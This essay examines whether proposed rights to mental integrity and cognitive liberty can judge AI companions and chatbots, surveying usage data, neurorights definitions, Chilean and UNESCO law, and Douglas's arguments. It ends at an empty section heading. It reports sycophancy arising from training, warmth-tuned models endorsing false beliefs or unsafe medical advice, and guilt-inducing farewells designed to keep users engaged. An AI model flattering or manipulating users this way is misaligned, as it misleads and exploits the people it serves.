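# Mental integrity as a standard for judging emotionally influential AI systems

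## What are emotionally influential AI systems, and what would a standard for them have to do?

An emotionally influential AI system is one whose design or use regularly changes its users' moods, attachments or beliefs. The best-known examples are AI companions, which are chatbots that people build or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. General assistants such as ChatGPT also count when people go to them for comfort. Some philosophers and lawyers propose judging such systems by whether they respect the user's mental integrity, because they think the mind deserves protection comparable to what the body already has. Whether that proposal works depends partly on how these systems influence people and partly on what a standard should do.

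### The systems and the people who use them

Companion apps are the most visible emotionally influential AI systems. Replika, which dates from 2017, lets users design and name an avatar, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and talk to it by voice. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five companion apps, quotes one app store description that offers "support, companionship, solace" and another that offers a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), though that count may well include people who tried the app only once.

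General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, have far more users than companion services. Their makers sell them mainly for writing, coding and finding information. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 44% used ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer used Character.AI, a companion service (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

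Some AI systems read a person's emotional state and respond to it. Companions and assistants both do this, so it is better thought of as a capacity than as a separate kind of product. In a chatbot, it mostly happens in the text itself. A message contains signs of grief or anger, and the model produces a reply that suits them. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology, calls this "emulated empathy" because the model generates language that evokes feeling without any human understanding or experience behind it.

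Companions and assistants are also hard to tell apart in practice. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. People generally used each product as its maker intended, but some used Replika as a writing assistant and some used ChatGPT as a confidant. Users of both products liked the same things, such as personalised replies and a partner that is always available and patient.

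Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend heavily on what the survey asks. In the same Pew survey, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by a research centre at Elon University, gives a much higher figure of 27% of US adult internet users, but it counts anyone who has used a language model "to amuse or entertain themselves". A fifth of that 27% had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's figure for companionship.

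Other surveys have found higher numbers. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). So occasional use is common, but only a minority use AI this way daily, at least among adults.

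Most of this use happens outside companion apps. According to JCOTS, only 5% of the people in the UK survey who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, put such use at roughly 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, which is still a great many when the total runs to billions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that affective conversations seem to cluster among the more engaged users.

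JCOTS concludes that separating AI companions from chatbots that people use for companionship is not meaningful for policy purposes. That seems right in that both can influence users emotionally, but how a product is marketed still gives some indication of how it behaves. The same report cites a test of 25 chatbots on simulated adolescent health crises, in which general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion products 22% of the time. A standard should therefore cover both without assuming that they behave alike.

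### How a chatbot comes to affect mood and belief

Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI typically begins as a by-product of a task. For example, someone might ask a general assistant to soften an angry email to a colleague. They argue that the usual picture of a lonely person seeking out a companion is largely inaccurate.

The chatbot's first attraction is its availability. At that hour friends are asleep, and even a friend who is awake may judge the user or be tired of the subject. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, reports that chatbots attract users because they are always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and because confiding in them creates none of the obligations that come with confiding in a person. So while asking for help with the email, the user mentions that the colleague has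 been making work miserable for months.

A warm reply arrives within seconds. It might acknowledge that the situation sounds exhausting, offer a kinder reading of the colleague's behaviour and suggest waiting until morning. A large language model produces such text by predicting which words are likely to come next, after further training has shaped its tone. People respond to social cues in language more or less automatically, so the reply can feel like sympathy even to a reader who knows that nobody wrote it. By this point the system has improved the user's mood.

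Unlike a search engine, a chatbot has a stable persona that a user's feelings can attach to. It speaks in the first person and keeps a coherent character over time. Developers work on this deliberately through "persona" training, which tunes a model's tone to make it more appealing. Users also shape the persona themselves. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 19% of those it classed as companion users had named their chatbot and 28% had told it how to treat them.

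Memory makes the user's attachment specific to that assistant. An assistant that has stored last night's conversation can ask how the colleague took the email. The user doesn't have to tell the story again, and the replies fit them better than a stranger's would. These stored details also make the system more influential, since an appeal that draws on what a person fears or is proud of works better than a general one.

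By now the assistant can affect the user's beliefs as well. It has heard only one side of a quarrel. If the user writes that the colleague is plainly acting out of malice, the assistant can question this or go along with it, and models are known to tend toward going along. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Sycophancy comes in part from a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement, whether or not anyone intended it.

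Making a model warmer can also make it less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

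Companies also make choices about the product around the model. A company that measures success by time spent, messages sent and return visits has a reason to favour whatever raises those numbers. JCOTS lists features that do so: follow-up questions at the end of every reply, points and daily login streaks, and farewells in which the chatbot expresses distress that the user is leaving. Users' approval also gives companies a reason to favour engaging designs. Manoli and colleagues recount that after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, complaints led the company to restore the model for a time and to make its successor "warmer and friendlier".

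In the last step, an exchange that went better than expected changes what the user believes a chatbot is good for, and therefore where they turn for support the next time they have a bad day. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, and they cite a month-long trial in which stated preferences for support moved away from humans and toward AI.

Researchers have some evidence for each link in this chain, but much less for the chain as a whole. JCOTS acknowledges that little evidence ties particular design features to emotional harm across a population. Each of these features can also benefit users. Follow-up questions help people learn what a system can do, and constant availability can help someone having a panic attack at three in the morning.

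### Moral rights and legal rights

Proposals to protect the mind usually take the form of rights, which can be moral or legal. A moral right is a claim that a person has on others whether or not any law recognises it. A legal right is a claim that a legal system recognises and that a court or agency can enforce. Either can exist without the other. A friend who repeats something told in confidence violates a moral right, but usually not a legal one. A shopper's right to return a kettle within fourteen days exists only because a legislature created it.

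A right to mental integrity is a claim that others not interfere in certain ways with a mind that is whole, working and one's own. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to control one's own mind, which includes being free from interference and choosing what may change it. Either could be a moral right, a legal right or both, but an argument for the moral right does not by itself establish the legal one. A moral right can leave room for judgement about individual cases, whereas a legal right has to give companies fair notice of what it forbids and depend on facts that a court can establish.

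### What a usable standard has to do

Four demands follow from the way these systems work and from the uses that regulators, designers and users would have for a standard.

1. It separates wrongful influence from ordinary influence.
2. People can apply it with evidence they can actually obtain.
3. It adds something to the concepts that ethics and law already have.
4. A designer can learn from it what to change.

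Wrongful influence is hard to separate from ordinary influence because people constantly affect one another's moods and beliefs, mostly without doing anything wrong. Suppose someone has just had a bad job interview. A friend says the panel was lucky to meet them. An hour later, a salesman on commission says the jacket they are trying on makes them look like someone who gets hired. Both remarks lift the listener's mood and go beyond the evidence, and the listener examines neither very closely. Most people would still call the friend's remark kind and the salesman's at least suspect.

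It is hard to say why, because the method is much the same in both cases. The effects could even be the reverse of what we'd expect, since the consolation might keep the listener from preparing properly next time and the jacket might really help. That leaves motive, which is hard to apply to a chatbot. Its maker has a commercial interest, like the salesman, but the chatbot remembers the listener's history, as the friend does, and earns no commission on any particular sentence. As JCOTS points out, a design feature can also cause harm that nobody intended, so a test for bad intentions alone would miss much of what worries people.

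A clumsy standard would condemn much of the ordinary good that users report. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI. One respondent wrote that AI does not care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does", and a standard has to provide a way to judge whether that is a complaint.

The need for obtainable evidence rules out some attractive criteria. A test of whether a reply bypassed the user's reasoning, for example, would be hard to apply because the companies hold most of the relevant records. Bengio and colleagues name limited access to real interaction data as a major obstacle to research on autonomy. Surveys are easier to run but often cannot establish causation. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but its researchers said they could not tell whether the loneliness came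 first. Ordinary benchmarks can miss problems too, since the warm models described earlier scored about as well on them as more reliable models did. Outsiders can still hold long test conversations with a system and record what it does, collect chat logs from willing users, and run randomised trials, so a workable standard would depend on facts that these methods can establish.

A new standard also has to add something to older ideas such as deception, manipulation, negligence and autonomy. Bengio and colleagues explain autonomy partly through "authenticity", which means having values and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or deception. That is already close to the idea of a mind that is one's own. If every violation of mental integrity is also a plain case of deception or carelessness, a right to mental integrity may be rhetorically useful but will not change any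 verdicts.

Lastly, a standard has to produce findings specific enough for a designer to act on. If the finding is that a chatbot's farewell messages make users feel guilty for leaving, an engineer knows what to remove, which isn't the case if the finding is only that the chatbot is too influential. For similar reasons, JCOTS recommends that legislation target design features rather than content. Shi and colleagues propose similarly specific changes, such as a cap on what a system remembers from emotionally supportive conversations and a notice when a task has turned into emotional support.

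These demands conflict. Minutes of use per day are easy to measure and limit, but they do not distinguish use that comforts a lonely person from use that traps them. A test of whether an influence bypassed someone's judgement comes much closer to what seems wrong with the salesman, but this is far harder to observe.

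## What do the proposed rights to mental integrity and cognitive liberty say?

The rights to mental integrity and cognitive liberty come from a debate about brain technology, such as headsets that record brain activity and implants that change it. Scholars in that debate group these rights, and a few others, under the name neurorights. Most of them wrote their definitions with such devices in mind, so whether a definition also covers a chatbot, which influences people only through words, depends on its exact wording.

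### Cognitive liberty and mental self-determination

Cognitive liberty, the earlier of the two ideas, was introduced by Boire in 2001 and Sententia in 2004, according to Blasi Casagran (2025) in *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe*. Both worried mainly about the state. Sententia argued that the First Amendment forbids the US government to manipulate citizens' minds by force, and called control over one's own consciousness "the necessary substrate for just about every other freedom". Freedom of speech or religion is worth little to someone whose beliefs another person controls. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, note that Sententia meant cognitive liberty as an update of freedom of thought, the existing human right that protects inner thought absolutely.

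In 2013 Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, divided cognitive liberty into two parts. People may use technology to change their own mental states, and nobody may use it on them by coercion or without their consent. The two parts can support opposing claims about companion apps. An adult who wants a romantic chatbot can appeal to the first against a ban, while a user whose chatbot has changed them in ways they never agreed to can appeal to the second. A regulator that cites cognitive liberty therefore needs to say which part it means.

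A year later Bublitz and Merkel argued that people have a right to mental self-determination, the mind's equivalent of bodily integrity, and that protecting the brain is not enough to secure it. Brainwashing need not cause any major change in the brain's structure, and it is despicable because of what it does to the victim's mind. Their right, as quoted in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, protects people from "severe interferences by the state and third parties". Third parties would include companies, which Sententia's constitutional argument did not cover. Without the word "severe", the right would cover every unwelcome remark.

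### Four rights and three conditions

Ienca and Andorno turned these ideas into four separate rights:

- Cognitive liberty, which they limit to a right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology.
- Mental privacy, which protects information recorded from a person's brain against access by others.
- Mental integrity, which protects against unauthorised and harmful changes to the brain's processing.
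- Psychological continuity, which protects a person's identity and habits of thought from changes that others make without consent.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already contains a right to mental integrity, in Article 3. Ienca and Andorno thought this provision amounted to little more than a right to mental health, and they wanted it to protect people from misuse of neurotechnology too. For an action to count as a threat to mental integrity in their sense, it has to meet three conditions:

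1. It has to "involve the direct access to and manipulation of neural signaling".
2. It has to "be unauthorized", which means that it happens without "the informed consent of the signal generator", the person whose brain produces the signals.
3. It has to "result in physical and/or psychological harm".

Suppose a hacker breaks into a brain-controlled wheelchair and overrides the user's signals. The attack meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if the user is harmed.

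A companion app's farewell messages might make a user feel so guilty about leaving that they stay up late every night and become miserable. The user suffers and never agreed to this treatment, so the case plausibly meets the second and third conditions. But the chatbot affects the user's brain only through text the user reads, so it hasn't directly accessed or manipulated a neural signal. Since all three conditions are necessary, the right as written doesn't cover chatbots, however much harm they do.

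Ienca and Andorno focused on neurotechnology because they saw it as a greater threat to the mind than earlier methods. They acknowledged that interrogation threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners existed, and that drugs and hypnosis threatened mental integrity. But interrogation works only through "proxy-processes such as speech", and they considered drugs and hypnosis less reliable and less selective than electrodes.

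Hypnosis is an awkward example for their argument because hypnotists also work through speech. If hypnosis can threaten mental integrity, then words sometimes can, and the first condition excludes some threats that they recognize. Their point about reliability is also empirical, so evidence that chatbots can predictably steer people's moods would weaken it.

Their right to psychological continuity comes closer to covering chatbots. It doesn't require harm, and they apply it to subliminal advertising, in which marketers try to change viewers' preferences by showing an image for less than 30 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. The image reaches the brain through the eyes, just as a chatbot's text does. Subliminal advertising seems wrong because viewers cannot examine an influence they cannot perceive. Chatbot users can at least read every word of a reply, though they may not realise why it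 affects them.

### Broader versions

Other proposals define the right more broadly. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, defined mental integrity as "the individual's mastery of his mental states and his brain data". Nobody may read, spread or alter these without the person's consent "in order to condition the individual in any way". Under this wording, a violation requires neither harm nor direct contact with the brain. Lavazza left out harm deliberately, arguing that spying on people's thoughts restricts their autonomy even if nothing bad follows.

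Under this definition, the guilt-inducing farewell violates mental integrity if someone designed it to keep users talking. The problem is that the salesman who praises the jacket would also violate the customer's mental integrity. Perhaps even the friend who consoles someone after a bad interview would violate it, since the friend means to change how the listener feels and doesn't ask first.

Lavazza wanted engineers to build protection into neural prostheses. Each device should detect and signal any unauthorised reading or alteration of brain data, and be able to stop it. A designer can follow this instruction for an implant, because unauthorised access is a recognisable technical event. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because supportive and manipulative messages arrive through the same channel and may look alike.

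The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and a group of 25 researchers made a different proposal in 2017, calling for neurorights in international human rights treaties. Yuste has since campaigned for legal reform through the Neurorights Foundation. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, lists Yuste's proposed rights as personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias. The list doesn't include mental integrity as a separate right, although the 2017 group mentioned it as part of individual identity. The rights to augmentation and to protection from bias are about fairness, so they have little bearing on a chatbot that changes someone's mood. The right to free will is more relevant, but free will would be very hard for a court to measure.

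Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, has proposed one of the broadest versions of cognitive liberty. *Minding Rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote, quotes it as "the right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences". This right includes freedom of thought, mental privacy, the freedom to alter one's own mind, and the right to consent to changes or refuse them.

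Farahany presents cognitive liberty as a general idea of liberty for the digital age, so it applies to chatbots without being extended. She doesn't treat the right as absolute and would balance it against the burdens it places on society. But the definition alone doesn't settle which changes a user has consented to, for example when they open an app for company and come away with a different view of their marriage.

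### What the definitions protect

Definitions of mental integrity differ most in what the right protects. Cassinadri compares several groups of definitions, and the assessment of the guilt-inducing farewell differs under each.

Lavazza's definition is one of several that protect control over one's own mind. Under these definitions, the farewell is a violation as soon as it changes the user's feelings without their agreement. Cassinadri objects that violations would then be so common that the right would become trivial. Bodily integrity does not have this problem, since nobody thinks that accidentally touching a stranger's hair violates it.

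The philosopher Thomas Douglas has tried to fix this with a significance threshold. Whether an influence crosses the threshold depends on how many mental states it affects, how central they are to the person, and how large and lasting the change is. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel reply that the threshold is unclear, or at least hard to apply in practice. One evening of guilt would presumably fall below it and a year of such evenings might not, but an evaluator cannot tell from Douglas's criteria where in between to draw the line.

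Ienca and Andorno's approach protects people from mental harm, so the guilt-inducing farewell matters only if it leaves the user worse off. Harm is easier to work with than control because medical ethics already grades it by magnitude, severity, duration and reversibility. Zohny and colleagues accept only one kind of harm, alienation, the distressing experience that some of one's mental states are not one's own. This is because they take integrity to mean having a whole and coherent mental life. On their view, the user has no complaint unless the guilt feels foreign. That seems too narrow, since successful manipulation often leaves people thinking the resulting wish is their own.

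A third approach protects identity and agency. Lavazza, writing later with Giorgi, proposed protecting the mental states and processes that are central to a person's "identity, autonomy and worth". The farewell would violate such a right only if it affected these central states or processes, for example if months of it weakened the user's ability to decide how to spend an evening. This approach suits the most alarming cases, such as a user who builds their life around a delusion, but is less useful for protecting someone who is simply miserable.

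Wajnerman-Paz and colleagues base their proposal on healthy mental function. They propose a right to support that restores, sustains and helps develop mental functions, and a right against interventions that undermine these functions or their development. The farewell would violate the second right if the lost sleep damaged the user's concentration or memory.

The reference to development matters for young users. A definition that covers only distress or lost abilities would exclude the case of a teenager who never learns to get over a quarrel because a chatbot always soothes them. The weakness of the approach, as Cassinadri points out, is that people's mental capacities vary so much that nobody has a good baseline for normal function.

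### Cassinadri's three-part definition

Cassinadri combines parts of these accounts and treats the result as a moral right, without arguing for a new legal one. An influence violates the right to mental integrity if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a significant bypassing influence, whether direct or indirect.
2. It happens without the person's informed consent.
3. It produces mental harm.

The first condition replaces Ienca and Andorno's requirement that neural signals be manipulated directly. A bypassing influence, a term Cassinadri takes from Douglas, does not engage the person's autonomous and rational thought. The change is based on an example by Zohny and colleagues, in which a device records information from one brain and delivers it to another by stimulation. The device manipulates neural signals directly, yet the receiver might perceive the information much as if they had heard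 it, think it over and decide that it's false. The moral significance of an influence depends on how much control people have over it, and directness is only a rough guide to that control.

With this change, a chatbot can in principle violate the right. Whether a conversation ever really bypasses someone's reasoning is a separate dispute.

Cassinadri says mental harm can be phenomenological (suffering or distress) or functional (an impaired or missing mental capacity), and either kind is enough. The harm can also involve a device that has become part of someone's mind. Rita Leggett, who had epilepsy, received an implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to experience it as part of herself. Doctors later removed it although she wanted to keep it, and Cassinadri describes the resulting mental harm as severe and irreversible.

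Harm also distinguishes mental integrity from cognitive liberty. In a thought experiment by Douglas, someone manipulates a man called Lucien into feeling gloomy during a dream, and a second manipulator then makes him less gloomy. Both interfere with Lucien's mind in a way he can't assess, so in Cassinadri's view both violate his cognitive liberty. Only the first harms him, so only the first violates his mental integrity. Every violation of mental integrity is therefore also a violation of cognitive liberty, but the reverse does not hold.

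This distinction matters for AI companions because many users report feeling better after talking to them. A chatbot that cheered people up in ways they couldn't assess might violate their cognitive liberty, but it wouldn't violate their mental integrity unless it also harmed them. Cognitive liberty is therefore probably the better basis for objecting to a comforting but manipulative chatbot.

Mental privacy concerns who can get information about a person's mind. Lavazza and Giorgi treat it as part of mental integrity, on the grounds that exposing people's thoughts damages them. Cassinadri disagrees, partly because a person who never learns of a leak has no reason to start censoring their own thoughts. To show that the rights can come apart, Cassinadri describes three attacks on a patient with a deep brain stimulator, an implant that treats illness with electrical pulses:

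| Attack | Cognitive liberty | Mental privacy | Mental integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker damages brain tissue by overstimulating it, knowing nothing about the patient | Violated | Not violated | Violated |
| A spy briefly takes control of the device that programs the implant but changes nothing | Violated | Violated | Not violated |
| A hacker uses stolen data about the patient's chronic pain to make it worse | Violated | Violated | Violated |

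Similarly, a company that leaked chat logs containing a user's confessions would violate the user's privacy immediately, but it would violate their mental integrity only if the leak then harmed their mind, for instance by causing severe anxiety once they found out.

Cassinadri treats psychological continuity as a special case of mental integrity, covering harm to a person's personality, identity or sense of self. Ienca and Andorno, by contrast, introduced psychological continuity partly to deal with cases that involve no harm. A subliminal advertisement that changed someone's taste in soft drinks could violate psychological continuity on their account, but would violate cognitive liberty at most on Cassinadri's.

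The weakest part of the definition is the word "significant". Cassinadri uses Douglas's criteria but admits that no clear threshold exists, using perfume as an example. Wearing a scent that slightly affects other people's emotions is harmless, but a chemist whose perfume made everyone fall in love with him would have gone too far. AI companions fall somewhere between these cases, and the definition does not determine which one they are closer to.

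### What governments and UNESCO have adopted

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 through Law 21.383. According to *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026), the law requires scientific and technological development to respect people's lives and their physical and psychological integrity, and directs lawmakers to protect brain activity in particular, along with information that comes from it. The requirement to respect psychological integrity could conceivably apply to a chatbot, but the specific protection is for the brain.

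Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case against Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets that record the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought one and objected to how Emotiv stored and used the recordings. The court found violations of psychological integrity and privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

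The ruling is an important precedent for brain data, but it barely addresses emotional influence. Girardi complained that the company kept recordings, so the judges did not have to decide when changing someone's mood or beliefs becomes a violation.

Some American states protect brain data through privacy statutes, which are more explicit about their limits. California added neural data to its list of sensitive personal information in 2024, but according to Horiuchi the definition excludes anything a company infers from non-neural sources. The amendment therefore does not apply if a company infers from a user's messages that the user is depressed, although other privacy rules might.

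The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a wider view in November 2025, when they adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Farahany co-led the expert group that drafted it. A Recommendation is non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on (UN News, 2025), so a user could not sue a company for ignoring it.

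Paragraph 17 matters most for chatbots because it applies the Recommendation's ethical principles not only to neural data but also to indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples.

Horiuchi reads the Recommendation's ethical scope as one that can also include inferences from written text. In Horiuchi's example, an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score falls within that scope whether it comes from a headset or from the applicant's writing and old posts. The same reasoning would cover a companion app that infers from a user's messages that they are grieving and stores that inference.

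Paragraphs 85 and 86 also cover how companies handle such data. UNESCO asks countries to consider treating it as sensitive personal data, and recommends safeguards against sharing it without a legal basis or explicit opt-in and against using it for targeted advertising without prior consent. These protections would be useful for people who confide in a chatbot.

But they concern what a company learns about someone's mind, which is closer to mental privacy than to mental integrity. A chatbot that sends everyone the same farewell could make a user feel guilty for leaving without inferring or storing anything about them.

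The Recommendation also addresses manipulation, but more narrowly. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it bans using neural data for manipulation in recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people, and limits the use of such data for nudging. These provisions would not apply to an ordinary chat app, which collects no neural data.

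These developments have also not settled whether the mind needs new rights. According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, the Advisory Committee of the UN Human Rights Council leaned towards strengthening existing human rights by reinterpreting them in its report on neurotechnology.

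## Is there a distinct right here, or familiar wrongs under a new name?

Critics of mental integrity mostly accept that people can wrong one another by tampering with their minds, but they doubt that a new right is needed to explain why. If a chatbot lies to a user, that is deception, and if it preys on their loneliness, that is exploitation. Both concepts are much older than the writing on neurorights. Some lawyers also object that existing human rights already protect the mind. That objection is distinct from the first, because a wrong could be morally distinctive and still be covered by a decades-old treaty.

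### Three reasons for a legal right

In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) describe an intruder who creeps into a bedroom and injects the sleeper with a tiny amount of sterile saline, which has no noticeable effect. Entering the room was already a trespass, but the injection makes the intrusion worse, and a right to bodily integrity explains why. Douglas and Forsberg define the right to mental integrity similarly, as a right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind. Unlike Cassinadri's definition, theirs doesn't require harm.

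Douglas and Forsberg appeal to intuition by comparing two cases. In the first, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and secretly slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the second, the barista thinks the customer looks wheezy and secretly slips in a mild, short-acting asthma drug, which helps him breathe more easily for a few hours. The barista means well both times, and both drugs affect the body in similar ways and to a similar degree. Yet Douglas and Forsberg think that giving the antidepressant is more seriously wrong, or at least wrong in a different way. They suggest that giving it also breaks a duty not to interfere with other people's minds.

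The comparison works only if the cases don't differ in other relevant ways, and they differ in several. Sadness, unlike wheezing, can be a fitting response to events. If the customer's father died last week, the antidepressant takes away a fitting response to the death. A lifted mood might also lead him to agree to something he would otherwise have refused, so the antidepressant threatens his autonomy more than the asthma drug does. And a barista who decides how a customer ought to feel is arguably being more disrespectful than one who worries about his lungs. Each of these differences could explain the intuition that the antidepressant is worse without appealing to a distinct right to mental integrity. Some readers may not share that intuition, and may think that secretly drugging someone's coffee is equally bad whatever the drug does.

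The pair also proves little about chatbots, because both baristas put something into the customer's body. For influence that never touches the body, Douglas and Forsberg rely on intuitions about brainwashing. Their examples are hypnotising people against their will, changing their desires with subliminal images, and showing them distressing pictures whenever they do something the authorities dislike. These seem wrong, and their physical effects don't explain why, but coercion and manipulation might, without any new right.

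Their next rationale is consistency with the right to bodily integrity. Some philosophers base that right on self-ownership. People who own themselves presumably own their minds too, and on theories that locate the self in the mind, the case for protecting the mind is even stronger than the case for protecting the body. Other philosophers base the bodily right on people's interest in running their own lives, which hypnosis without consent threatens as much as an assault does.

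This seems right, but a shared justification doesn't guarantee rights of the same strength. People can live together without touching strangers but not without affecting one another's thoughts and moods. Douglas and Forsberg allow for this by calling the support "defeasible", meaning that other considerations could outweigh it.

They use their last rationale, technological development, mainly to answer objections. One objection is that nobody can really control another person's mind, so the mind needs no protection. Another is that most interference involves drugs or surgery, which the law on bodily integrity already covers. In reply, they describe a housemate who notices that a runner's leg has been sore since a half-marathon. While the runner sleeps, the housemate holds magnets just above their scalp and stimulates the brain areas responsible for pain. The pain fades for several days. The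 housemate has acted wrongly but never touched the runner, so a law against unwanted touching fits the case poorly.

They also mention endless newsfeeds and randomised rewards in computer games. If a right to mental integrity covers these, a right to bodily integrity is no substitute for it. The same would apply to companion apps.

A third objection is that courts can't detect changes in a person's mental state. English criminal law does treat some psychological injury as bodily harm, but only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness and medical experts support the claim. Douglas and Forsberg think brain imaging could make subtler changes provable. Imaging would hardly help with chatbots, since few users will have had a brain scan before and after a conversation.

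Douglas and Forsberg take no position on whether the three rationales justify a legal right, and say they are "not at all convinced that they do". A regulator who cited the chapter as establishing the right would be misreading it.

### Douglas's argument by elimination

Douglas has since defended a moral right more directly. Douglas, Forsberg and Savulescu (2026) again argue from intuition, but now for a moral right, in *An Intuitive Argument for a Moral Right Against Mental Interference*. Douglas (2024) works through a series of cases in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* to show that no other explanation is enough.

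The series begins with Lucien, the man from the dream example, who has been feeling gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate attaches electrodes to his head and stimulates the mood centres of his brain. His mood improves for a week, and there are no other effects. Douglas thinks this wrongs Lucien, and then changes the story to rule out rival explanations one at a time:

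- **He had no chance to refuse.** This is true, but people also compliment strangers without asking first. A right to refuse something has to depend on some further right against it.
- **He lost control of his mood.** Suppose a brain tumour had fixed his gloom at a level he couldn't change. He then had no control to lose, and the housemate still seems to wrong him.
- **His mood became less independent of other people.** Suppose a malicious barista had been causing the gloom by spiking his coffee. Someone else was already responsible for his mood.
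- **The housemate interfered with his reasoning.** Suppose the gloom occurs only in wordless dreams that Lucien never remembers. Making the dreams less gloomy doesn't affect any of his waking thoughts.
- **The housemate interfered with his body.** Suppose the current changed his brain just as much but had no mental effect. That seems less serious, so the body can't be the whole explanation.

Douglas concludes that a right against mental interference best explains the wrong that remains.

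The argument depends on readers still feeling that something is wrong after Douglas has removed almost everything that usually makes such acts wrong. When the story gets to the forgotten dreams, Douglas says only that the housemate wrongs Lucien "at least mildly". It is also hard to imagine someone creeping up to a sleeper with electrodes without thinking about the risk, even though Douglas stipulates that there is none. So the intuition does count as evidence, but it is fairly weak and supports a fairly small wrong.

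Applying the argument to chatbots also takes a further step, because Douglas begins with a deliberately narrow class of interference, in which someone alters a mental state by purely physical means. Stimulating a person's brain until they believe it will rain is interference, while telling them the forecast is not. Deception, threats and suggestive associations lie in between.

To explore that middle ground, Douglas imagines the housemate playing a sound while Lucien dreams. The sound resembles the buzz of a lamp that was on when Lucien recently received good news, and the association makes his dream happier. Although the sound works through a mental process, Douglas thinks this too seems like interference. The 2024 article leaves open how to include such cases without also condemning people who wear perfume on a date.

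In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas proposes that the right to mental integrity protects people against some actions that change their mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. The buzzing lamp gives Lucien no reason to be happier, unlike the forecast, which gives a person a reason to expect rain. Douglas thinks some psychological techniques can violate the right, including loot boxes (randomised prizes in computer games).

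### Are violations everywhere?

In the best-known critique, *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) argue that some experts define mental integrity so broadly that violations are everywhere, which trivialises the serious harms the right is supposed to prevent. Lavazza's definition is an obvious target because it seems to cover even a friend's consolation.

Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, replies by comparing mental integrity with the integrity of bodies, territories and data. In each case, the right protects a boundary because the system inside depends on it to hold together. But not every crossing violates the right. An invading army threatens a country's territorial integrity, but a lost hiker who wanders over the border doesn't. Similarly, a chatbot's compliment might affect a user's mood without threatening their mental integrity. A chatbot that made someone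 feel guilty every night until they could no longer settle their own feelings might threaten it.

This is a good answer to the objection that the right would forbid ordinary life. It is less useful to an evaluator, who would still have to work out when a mind is failing to hold together. Aas acknowledges many difficulties in specifying the right. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, by Zohny and colleagues, narrows it differently, counting only influences that bypass reasoning and reliably cause alienation.

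Zuk (2024) considers the same complaint about definitions based on autonomy in *Mental integrity, autonomy, and fundamental interests*, and thinks a modest revision can meet it. Zuk's more serious worry is that those definitions leave out people who aren't autonomous.

### Consent, and the difference between reading and altering minds

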